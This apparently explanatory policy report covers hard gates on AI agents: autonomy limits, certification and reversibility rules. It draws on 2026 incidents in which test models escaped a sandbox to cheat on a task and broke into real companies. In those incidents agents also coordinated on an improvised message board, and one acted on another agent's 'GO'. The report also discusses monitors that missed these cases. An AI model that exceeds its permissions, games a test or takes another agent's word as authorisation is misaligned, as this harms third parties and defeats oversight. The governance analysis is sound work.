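# Hard limits on AI agents: restricting autonomy and certifying access to finance, cyber and infrastructure systems

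## What a hard gate on an AI agent is and why gates are being proposed

A hard gate on an AI agent is a condition that the agent must meet before it may act on a computer system. Something other than the agent enforces the condition and blocks the action if it isn't met. A bank has such a gate if its payment system rejects every transfer that an AI agent starts unless a named employee has signed for it. A line in the agent's instructions telling it to ask before moving money is weaker, because the agent can misread the line or reason its way around it and move the money anyway.

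Proposals for hard gates concentrate on finance, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the power, water, transport, payment and communications systems whose failure would endanger many people or the economy. Much of it depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, where an error can open a valve rather than spoil data, as an error in an office system usually does. The proposals gained momentum between July and September 2026, when four large AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) each confirmed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

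### Agents, tool calls and permissions

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code, send messages or change records. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent differs from a chatbot in practice because it works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model runs under; the tools; and the environment, which determines what files and systems the agent can reach. Most policy debate centres on the model, but even a well-trained model can do damage through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, and gates mostly apply to those two parts.

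A tool call is an agent's request to use a tool, for example to read a file or restart a service. It is the smallest action that a gate can allow or refuse. In Anthropic's products, for instance, users can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. An agent could then read a calendar freely but need approval before sending an invitation.

Suppose a company's web server keeps running out of memory, and an engineer asks an AI model for help. The model might just explain what could cause the fault. Or it might read the server's settings and draft a corrected version for the engineer to check and install. Or it might have its own account on the server, write the new settings, restart the service and check whether the fault has gone.

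The model is the same in each case, and so is its capability, meaning what it is able to do regardless of what anyone permits. Its permissions differ. A permission is a right to read or change a particular system, granted by the system's owner. The model needs no permissions to answer questions, permission to read in order to draft, and permission to write and restart in order to make the change. Autonomy is how far the agent's designers let it operate without its user's involvement, and it can vary while permissions stay fixed. The agent with the server account could wait for approval before every restart, or it could work through the night unsupervised.

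People conflate capability, autonomy and permission, which causes confusion because different parties control them. A developer (the organisation that builds the model or agent) shapes capability through training. The product's design sets autonomy. The owner of the system being accessed grants permission, usually under the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. However, a capable enough agent can obtain access that nobody granted.

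### What makes a gate hard

Voluntary guidance describes what developers and operators (the organisations that put agents to work) should do, but doesn't require them to do it. In August 2026 the White House invited AI companies to discuss a voluntary testing framework. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the framework left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer. Guidance may well lead operators that take it seriously to build gates, but it doesn't restrict the agents of operators that ignore it.

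Monitoring differs from a gate mainly in timing. A monitor tracks what the agent does and raises an alarm, usually once the action is under way. A monitor that can block a tool call before it runs is a gate. Liability comes later still, when someone has to pay for the damage. It can be a strong incentive to be careful, but that depends on whether the victim notices the harm and can trace it to its source, and whether money can adequately repair it.

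Three kinds of hard gate recur in the proposals, and the web server can illustrate each.

- **A limit on autonomy** caps how far an agent may go on a given system without a person. The agent may draft and test the new settings, but only the engineer can trigger the restart.
- **Certification before access** keeps the agent out until a third party or an authority has stated that this agent, in this configuration and setting, meets stated requirements. The agent gets its server account only after an examiner has tested that exact combination of model, harness and tools.
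- **A reversibility requirement** confines the agent to actions whose effects someone can restore at acceptable cost within a stated time. The agent may edit settings that have a saved copy. It may not delete the customer database.

An operator can combine all three, and has reason to, because they fail in different ways. A limit on autonomy depends on the approver paying attention, a certificate on the examiner's tests resembling real use, and a reversibility rule on someone having worked out beforehand which actions can be undone. All three are also implemented in software, which can have flaws of its own.

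### The testing incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack so they know which safeguards it needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the model's full capability, developers run these tests without the safeguards used on the public versions. They rely instead on a hard gate called a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to keep the model off the internet whatever it tries.

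On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got through a hard gate. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get online. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test answers from its database. According to OpenAI, they were trying to cheat on the test.

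OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller history that is less flattering to the company. An agent first got online on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this within days. Agents that should have been working separately were also sharing discoveries on an improvised message board. When their activity brought the server down in early July, the people leading the response did not understand the significance of the message board. They rebuilt the server, testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

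Better monitoring might have been enough here. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the version of these monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

In one episode from the message board, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this for authorisation and carried on, though others declined to take part at all. This is a good argument for putting the check outside the agent, but the sandbox was also outside the agents, and they broke it.

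The incidents at Anthropic went differently. After OpenAI's disclosure the company searched its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In September a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. No model had to escape from anything. The test environments came from an outside partner, a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and the prompts told the models that they had no connection. Anthropic describes the four cases as follows:

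- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its reasoning recognised that the company was real.
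- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The repository's security systems removed the malicious package after roughly an hour, too late for the fifteen systems that had already run the code. Liability would also have been hard to enforce. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

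In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models seemed to treat everything they encountered as part of a simulation. Its researchers have since re-run Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. These findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but it has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate investigation.

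In the same study, Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught these behaviours.

Meta confirmed its own case on August 5. In a statement quoted by Reuters, it attributed the case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing company that had also built Anthropic's environments, and said the model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after investigating.

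*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular. The model got in with guessed or publicly exposed credentials and stopped after recognising that the companies were real. Google had not thought public disclosure was necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It also said that there had been no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

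Gemini's stopping is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same incident, it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

### How far the incidents reach

Containment failed in testing at four companies, but some of the failures shared a cause. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as those at other labs. The cases above therefore involve two separate problems: models broke out of one sandbox, and one supplier's environments were open all along. The open environments are arguably the more useful warning for anyone designing gates, because no clever attack was needed and the supplier and the labs had each assumed the environments were closed.

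Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online without any containment failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given the model internet access for a test.

We can't tell from this how often agents fail in commercial use, let alone on infrastructure. Anthropic's first report found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did, and the search missed a batch in which the fourth incident was later found. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. The failure rate could therefore be anywhere from negligible to alarming,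 depending on which runs count as opportunities to fail.

The test conditions were also unusual, because the models had orders to hack something and their ordinary safeguards were off. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness of its public product. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also ran a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training, and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but those transcripts are not customers' work either. And unlike a test model, a commercial agent has real permissions from its operator, so it can do harm without breaking into anything.

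Politicians still linked the incidents to infrastructure. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta on August 7 that such gaps could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems, and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Blunt Rochester (2026) also described the models' "successful efforts" to get online, which fits OpenAI's case but not Meta's, where the connection was open. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, said AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Two AI company leaders have also supported restraint, in statements that do not yet amount to a gate on access. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that his company would welcome safety requirements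 for frontier labs, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that development needed to slow down, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

People who want binding rules disagree about whether to apply them when a model is released or when it is deployed. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes two Indian executives. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing firm AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator that can demand tests and delay a model's release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, of TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary for now but make them binding for systems deployed in areas such as credit, insurance and public services. His proposal is closer to a hard gate on access, and it suits a country that mostly deploys models built elsewhere. However, it would not have covered the 2026 incidents, which all happened while developers or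 outside testers were evaluating the models.

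## Choosing what to restrict and whom to cover

Padmanabhuni's regulator would act when a developer releases a model, and Mangalwedhe's rules would apply when someone deploys it. Lawmakers have other options too. Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to order treatment chemicals and pay the suppliers. A law could bar the developer from releasing the underlying model until it passes certain tests. It could instead restrict the agent, for instance by banning agents that run for days unsupervised. It could restrict individual actions, so that any payment above a set sum needs an employee's signature. Or it could require the company to keep any agent out of its payment system and pump controls until that agent meets stated conditions.

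| Where the rule applies | Who must comply | What someone must measure | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Computing power used in training, or results on tests of dangerous capabilities | What the model is later connected to |
| The agent | Whoever assembles it, which may be a developer or an operator | How far it acts without its user, and with which tools | Later changes to the agent, and several agents acting together |
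| The single action | The operator | How much damage the action could do, and whether anyone could undo it | Harm from a series of harmless-looking actions |
| Access to a protected system | The system's owner | The identity, configuration and permissions of the agent asking to connect | Agents that break in, and every system outside the protected group |

Rules on models are the easiest to enforce, because few companies can afford to train the largest ones and regulators can measure computing power. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for legal caps on computing power, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses it, along with revenue, to determine which companies are covered. But a developer can't know whether its model will be used to summarise meetings or open valves, and a test strict enough for opening valves would be far too strict for summarising meetings. Rules on models also become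 much less effective once anyone can download an open-weight model.

A rule on agents comes closer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known such rule, a ban on the most autonomous agents. But agents change. Adding one tool can turn an agent that reads invoices into one that pays them, which makes any earlier assessment out of date.

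Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) concentrates more on actions. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible steps. This approach can miss harm that comes from a combination of harmless steps, as Mitchell and colleagues also warn. For example, an agent that reads a customer's file and then sends an email may have leaked the file.

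A practical advantage of access rules is that the owner of a system already decides who gets in. Six national cyber agencies strongly emphasize such rules in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, and China plans to have regulators decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors. But access rules have a serious gap, because agents can get in without permission, as OpenAI's test agents did with Hugging Face's database.

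### A ban on fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Hugging Face, sort AI systems into five levels by how much the programmer leaves to the model:

1. A **simple processor** produces output that has no effect on what the program does next. It might print a summary.
2. A **router** chooses between paths that the programmer wrote.
3. A **tool-calling** system chooses which tool to run and with what inputs.
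4. A **multi-step agent** also decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. A **fully autonomous agent** writes new code and runs it.

Only the fifth level would be off limits. Their best argument for drawing the line there is security. At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can build in protections such as blocking communication with outsiders. A fifth-level agent writes its own code and can open routes its developers never foresaw. A second paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), takes the same position in its title.

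Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, research and news, then considered how increasing autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They base this conclusion on reasoning and did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. They also find that greater autonomy has some benefits, such as allowing a system to give more help.

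Some people want fully autonomous AI because they hope to learn about human intelligence from it. Others want it because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, to be fully autonomous by nature, and they hope AGI will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI.

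Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for requiring a human check before any missile launch, but a weaker one against building the computers, because people caught the computers' error.

The ban also defines a fully autonomous agent inconsistently. In the paper's text, it is one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's table of levels drops that qualification, so any model that creates and executes new code reaches level five. The ban would then cover an ordinary coding assistant that writes a short script and tests it in a sandbox. The wording in the text is more sensible, but it makes an agent's classification depend on whether its constraints hold, and people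 may find out too late that they don't. OpenAI's test agents had predefined constraints, and nobody reading the sandbox's design would have put them at level five.

It is also unclear who would enforce the ban. Mitchell and colleagues don't name an authority or propose a penalty. They recommend that the field adopt a scale of autonomy levels, build reliable override systems and develop ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. The scale may be more useful than the ban, because a regulator could attach different conditions to different levels.

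### Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, worries about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Keep the Future Human treats this combination as AGI. A system strong in one of these properties can be a useful tool, and Aguirre proposes rules that tighten as a system combines more of them. He argues that nobody should build systems that are high in all three until their security can be guaranteed.

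The measures proposed to support this apply mainly to developers. Keep the Future Human lists standardised tracking of computing power, hard caps on it enforced through law and hardware, and strict liability for the developers of highly autonomous and general systems. Aguirre argues that society would lose "surprisingly little". Some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech, make scientific predictions or play games, are narrow, and Keep the Future Human places them well below the proposed limits on computation.

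One advantage of the tiers over Mitchell's ban is that they don't forbid a system merely for writing code. A developer could also keep two of the properties and give up the third. But someone has to decide where "high" begins. Regulators can measure computing power, but it's only a proxy for intelligence and generality, and a poor one for autonomy, which depends partly on how a company designs its product. The same model could belong in one tier as a chatbot and in another as an agent.

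A bigger problem for infrastructure access is that the three properties describe a system but not what it is connected to. An agent that only adjusts the chlorine in a town's water would rank low on generality, yet it could make the whole town ill. To catch it, a tier scheme would need a separate rule about where a system is used. Aguirre's scheme is meant to prevent the loss of control over AGI, so its failure to cover accidents at waterworks isn't really a fault.

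### Minimum requirements for agents in infrastructure

A third group of proposals would let companies build agents but set binding minimum requirements for those that work in infrastructure. Mangalwedhe's proposal and China's plans belong to this group, and the EU AI Act and some US state laws take a similar approach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has the most detailed public list of what such requirements might contain, but it isn't binding.

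The Australian Signals Directorate published this guidance in May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its central advice to governments, infrastructure operators and industry is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also ask whether they need an agent at all, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

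One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios illustrates the concern about access. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save trouble, gives it overly broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

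Much of the remaining advice follows from cases like this one:

- **Graduated autonomy.** Organisations should begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, extend an agent's access and independence in phases, and take them back after failures.
- **Human approval.** Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, should wait for a person.
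- **Controlled access.** Operators should keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any agent that isn't on it. They should check permissions at every request, since a permission checked only at start-up may no longer be valid.
- **Caution before efficiency.** Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains.

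All of this is recommendation, not law. The agencies include a disclaimer that the material is general, and they accept no liability for its use. A water company that gave an agent full control of its pumps would be ignoring the advice of six agencies, but it wouldn't be breaking any rule of theirs.

The guidance would also need work before a legislature could adopt it. It contains no test of what counts as low-risk. Operators are supposed to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the company that wants to use an agent also decides whether the task is safe enough for one. The agencies also don't seem to expect every organisation to keep its agents to low-risk tasks. They begin by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. They later recommend requiring both the agreement of several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes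 actions, which would be of little use to an organisation whose agents did only low-risk tasks.

The agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. A law that required proof of security before access would therefore require something the agencies doubt anyone can yet provide. Their advice points toward keeping agents out of critical systems for now, though the lack of reliable tests might also be a reason to delay the law.

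### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's government launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

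IMDA asks organisations to weigh risk against benefit for each use of an agent, rather than confining agents to low-risk tasks. It separates the factors that make an error more harmful from those that make one more likely. Harm depends on the setting, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted data, and how much an outside supplier controls. This approach suits a company deciding whether to deploy an agent better than a flat rule does, but it also makes it easy for a careless company to justify a risky deployment.

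Singapore's framework is not binding, but its advice is firmer on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises organisations not to use it unmodified in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle financial transactions. It also advises them to enforce human approval through system controls where possible, rather than through the agent's prompt.

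### China's plans and standards

China's approach gives the state a larger role. On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls this a typical top-down approach, built around 19 uses of agents in fields such as energy, health care and banking, and contrasts it with Singapore's bottom-up one.

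Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the framework, which has two provisions that matter for gates. The first divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over all of them. The second divides uses by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where agents may operate, and will use filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the authorities will rely mostly on self-assessment and on rules set by platforms and industry.

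As written, this scheme has regulators control access, whereas the six agencies would leave that to each system's owner. However, the guidelines don't specify which decisions fall into which class or what an agent must do to pass a test. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the guidelines as high-level opinions.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and some now exist. In June China published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find each other, interact and call tools (赵, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). These could help a system's owner recognise an agent and trace what it did, but they don't establish whether the agent is safe enough to admit.

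In July the national standards body approved the drafting of a mandatory standard that would set basic security requirements for agents that serve the public. 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, called it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security and expected it to give regulators a legal basis for supervision, testing and market admission. It seems to have been unfinished in November, when 周, 王 and 李 (2026), in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*, described the country's framework for agents and listed the May guidelines and the seven standards, but no mandatory one.

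Also that month, the industry ministry called for stronger management of agent devices' access to networks (中新网, *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026), and 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-regulation pact. *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026) reports that signatories promise measures such as monitoring running agents and cutting them off when they behave abnormally. So by late 2026 China had a policy that calls for gates, some of the technical groundwork and a voluntary pact, but apparently no binding security test for agents in force.

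Geopolitechs describes the Chinese attitude as deploying first and governing along the way. It reports that many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping control assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdowns. This position was easier to defend in May than in July, when OpenAI disclosed the escape from its sandbox.

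### The case against gating in advance

A common objection is that a broad definition will cover harmless software, and the definitions above give this some support. IMDA concedes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Mitchell and colleagues found people using the word for anything from a system that answers a single prompt to one that runs customer support over many steps. Their own definition covers software that can make "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which arguably includes a satellite navigation system that reroutes a driver around a traffic jam. Such a loose definition does little harm in a research paper, but a licensing law that used it could require permits for navigation software.

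Critics also say compliance favours large firms. Testing, documentation and outside audits can cost about the same whether a developer has ten customers or ten thousand, so a small firm pays more per customer. Geopolitechs expects companies selling agents for finance, health care or energy in China to have to compete on safety documents and third-party evaluations as well as on the quality of their models. Large firms may also help write the requirements; China Mobile, a large telecoms company, is one of three organisations leading work on the mandatory standard. The argument is plausible, but it is based more on reasoning about fixed costs than on data about agents.

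It's also unclear how much the economy would lose while companies waited for approval. 周 and colleagues cite a KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% could get a return on the investment. This could mean that delay would cost little, or that many projects couldn't survive an extra expense.

The deepest objection is that gates protect the wrong thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences and regard resilience as the most neglected one. For the water company, resilience would include staff who can still run the pumps by hand and backups that nobody can reach from the network. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued earlier that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology*,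 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and work to limit the adoption of AI. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their criticism therefore probably applies less to a temporary gate with a clear purpose than to a permanent ban.

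### How far narrow gates answer the objections

Defenders of gates can reply that a narrow rule on access avoids much of this, and they are partly right. Such a rule would apply only when an agent asks to change something in a protected system, so it would leave models and most agents alone.

Restricting access makes the problem of definitions much easier. The water company doesn't need a theory of agency if its rule covers all software that asks to write to the payment system. But the rule then also covers the simple script that has run the payroll for years. To exempt the script, the company has to tell agents apart from other software, and from people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent operating a screen as a person would can delete files or use stored card details without triggering an alert. Still, an owner can issue credentials and refuse everyone who lacks them, which is easier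 than defining autonomy in a statute. Limiting the number of systems that require credentials may be harder. China's list of 19 uses includes education and agriculture, and requiring credentials in every field on the list would affect much of the economy.

The best illustration of cost is Dayos, a Singapore-based software company that IMDA uses as a case study. Dayos replaced its internal IT help desk system with an agent, after scoring each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the last 10%, which includes security changes and software releases. The switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

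So a company can apply strict gates to a minority of actions and still save money, at least on IT requests and by its own account. But the sorting looks too lenient in putting password resets and access requests in the tier without an engineer, on the grounds that both are fully reversible. If a password reset goes to an intruder, Dayos can cancel it but can't recover what the intruder copied in the meantime. A reviewer only samples these decisions in biweekly audits. Narrow gates cost little when most actions fall outside them, which gives companies a reason to classify actions as harmless. They also don't help a small vendor that sells only to utilities, because every sale has to pass through the gate.

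The six agencies recommend both resilience and access gates. The two are largely compatible, though they may compete for funding. A gate at the protected system works the same way whichever model is behind the agent, so it suits a world where models are widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

But a gate on access only examines agents that request access, and the agents in the 2026 incidents didn't. A narrow rule might not have covered their targets either, since a list confined to power, water and payments would leave out Hugging Face and the public software repository. Lawmakers could lengthen the list, but that would make the gate broad again. Otherwise, such organisations have to rely on ordinary security and their ability to recover, and the argument for resilience is strongest in their case.

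A narrow restriction can also become permanent through neglect. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the forbidden 10% as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use. A regulator would have to go further and state in advance what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction. Otherwise, an agent that made fewer mistakes than the water company's own staff could stay barred indefinitely, much as Kapoor and colleagues fear.

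## Setting a limit on autonomy and testing an agent against it

Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't help much with supervision, because it ranks an agent that writes and runs code at the top even if an engineer approves every line first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, and treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability.

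### Five roles for the user

Suppose a water company wants to refill a town's reservoir overnight, when electricity is cheap, without letting the pressure in the pipes drop. The model, its tools and the pumps stay the same at every level, and only the role of the engineer on duty changes:

1. **Operator.** The engineer plans the night and sets the pumps. The agent helps on request, for instance by forecasting demand. It may suggest a change, but nothing happens until the engineer accepts it.
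2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan and the engineer edits it. They divide the work, so the agent might run the small booster pumps while the engineer runs the main ones. The engineer can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and runs the whole night, but asks the engineer about things it can't know, such as whether a pump that was vibrating last week is safe to use. The engineer can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
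4. **Approver.** The agent makes the routine decisions alone. It contacts the engineer only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires a signature, such as starting the standby pump.
5. **Observer.** The agent runs the pumps until morning and works around any problem itself. The engineer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and that's all.

In this scale, "operator" means the person doing the work, not the organisation that deploys the agent. Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits high-stakes work that takes expertise, so on their advice an agent with access to a town's pumps should mostly answer questions. They think the approver level suits work with many small decisions. They suspect the risks of the observer level outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions are sealed environments and tasks so complex that a person's intervention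 would make the result worse.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that gets its approvals from a second agent would still be at the approver level under this definition. In OpenAI's incident, one agent treated another's "GO" as authorisation and carried on. A legal limit would therefore have to require approval from a person.

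### Assisted evaluation

Most benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds on its own, so they don't show what role its user plays. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The examiner chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, then runs the agent without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at the observer level. If it doesn't, the examiner repeats the tasks with a user who may approve or reject the agent's proposals. If the agent still fails, the user also gives advice in the next round, and after that shares the work. The rounds continue until the agent passes. The user, who can be a person or another AI model, logs every intervention, and the examiner uses the log to determine the agent's level.

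Five rounds of testing would be expensive, so the examiner can start at the level the agent seems to be at, then add help if it fails or remove help if it passes.

In this example with invented numbers, two agents each run the reservoir task on 100 simulated nights per round, and the pass mark is 90%.

| Help from the engineer | Agent A (invented) | Agent B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% |
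| Approval or rejection | 78% | 97% |
| Approval and advice | 93% | 98% |

Agent A first passes when it can get advice, so it is at the consultant level. Agent B passes alone, so it is at the observer level. Lowering the pass mark to 75% would move Agent A up to approver, and raising it to 95% would move Agent B down to approver, even though neither agent has changed. Feng and colleagues leave the pass mark open, and a regulator would have to defend whatever number it chose. Chance also affects the result, since 94 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 88% to 97%.

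The bigger problem is that this procedure measures the minimum help an agent needs, but a legal limit concerns how much an agent will do without approval. Agent A failed on 38 nights when it worked alone. It gets the same level whether it stopped on those nights and waited for an engineer who never came or drained the reservoir without asking anyone. A reckless and incompetent agent would therefore get a low autonomy level, which could make it look like the safer choice for a sensitive system. Agent B gets the level that should worry a regulator most, even though it might wait for approval whenever the company wanted it to.

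The result also depends heavily on capability, even though the scale is meant to be separate from it. A better model in the same product, with the same approval buttons, would get a higher autonomy rating.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to demonstrate that their agent stays within that level, but Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation doesn't demonstrate this. To test the limit, an examiner would have to give the agent chances to exceed it. The examiner could reject the agent's plan, leave a request unanswered for hours, or leave a working password in a file, and then count how often the agent acts anyway.

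If an agent commits no violations in *n* independent runs, the examiner can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 clean runs would put the rate below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 23,500, roughly what Anthropic first reported for its own test runs, would take about 70,000 clean runs, all of which would have to resemble real use.

The limit is probably easier to enforce with a hard gate, such as a pump controller that rejects any start command without an engineer's signature. The examiner then has to test whether anyone can get around the signature check, which is still difficult but a more familiar security problem.

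### Inspecting the agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent's autonomy without running it. They read the code that connects the model to its tools and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two attributes concern impact: what actions the agent can take and how well its environment is sealed off. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents have a fixed course or an end, how often a person steps in, and what people can see of the agent's work.

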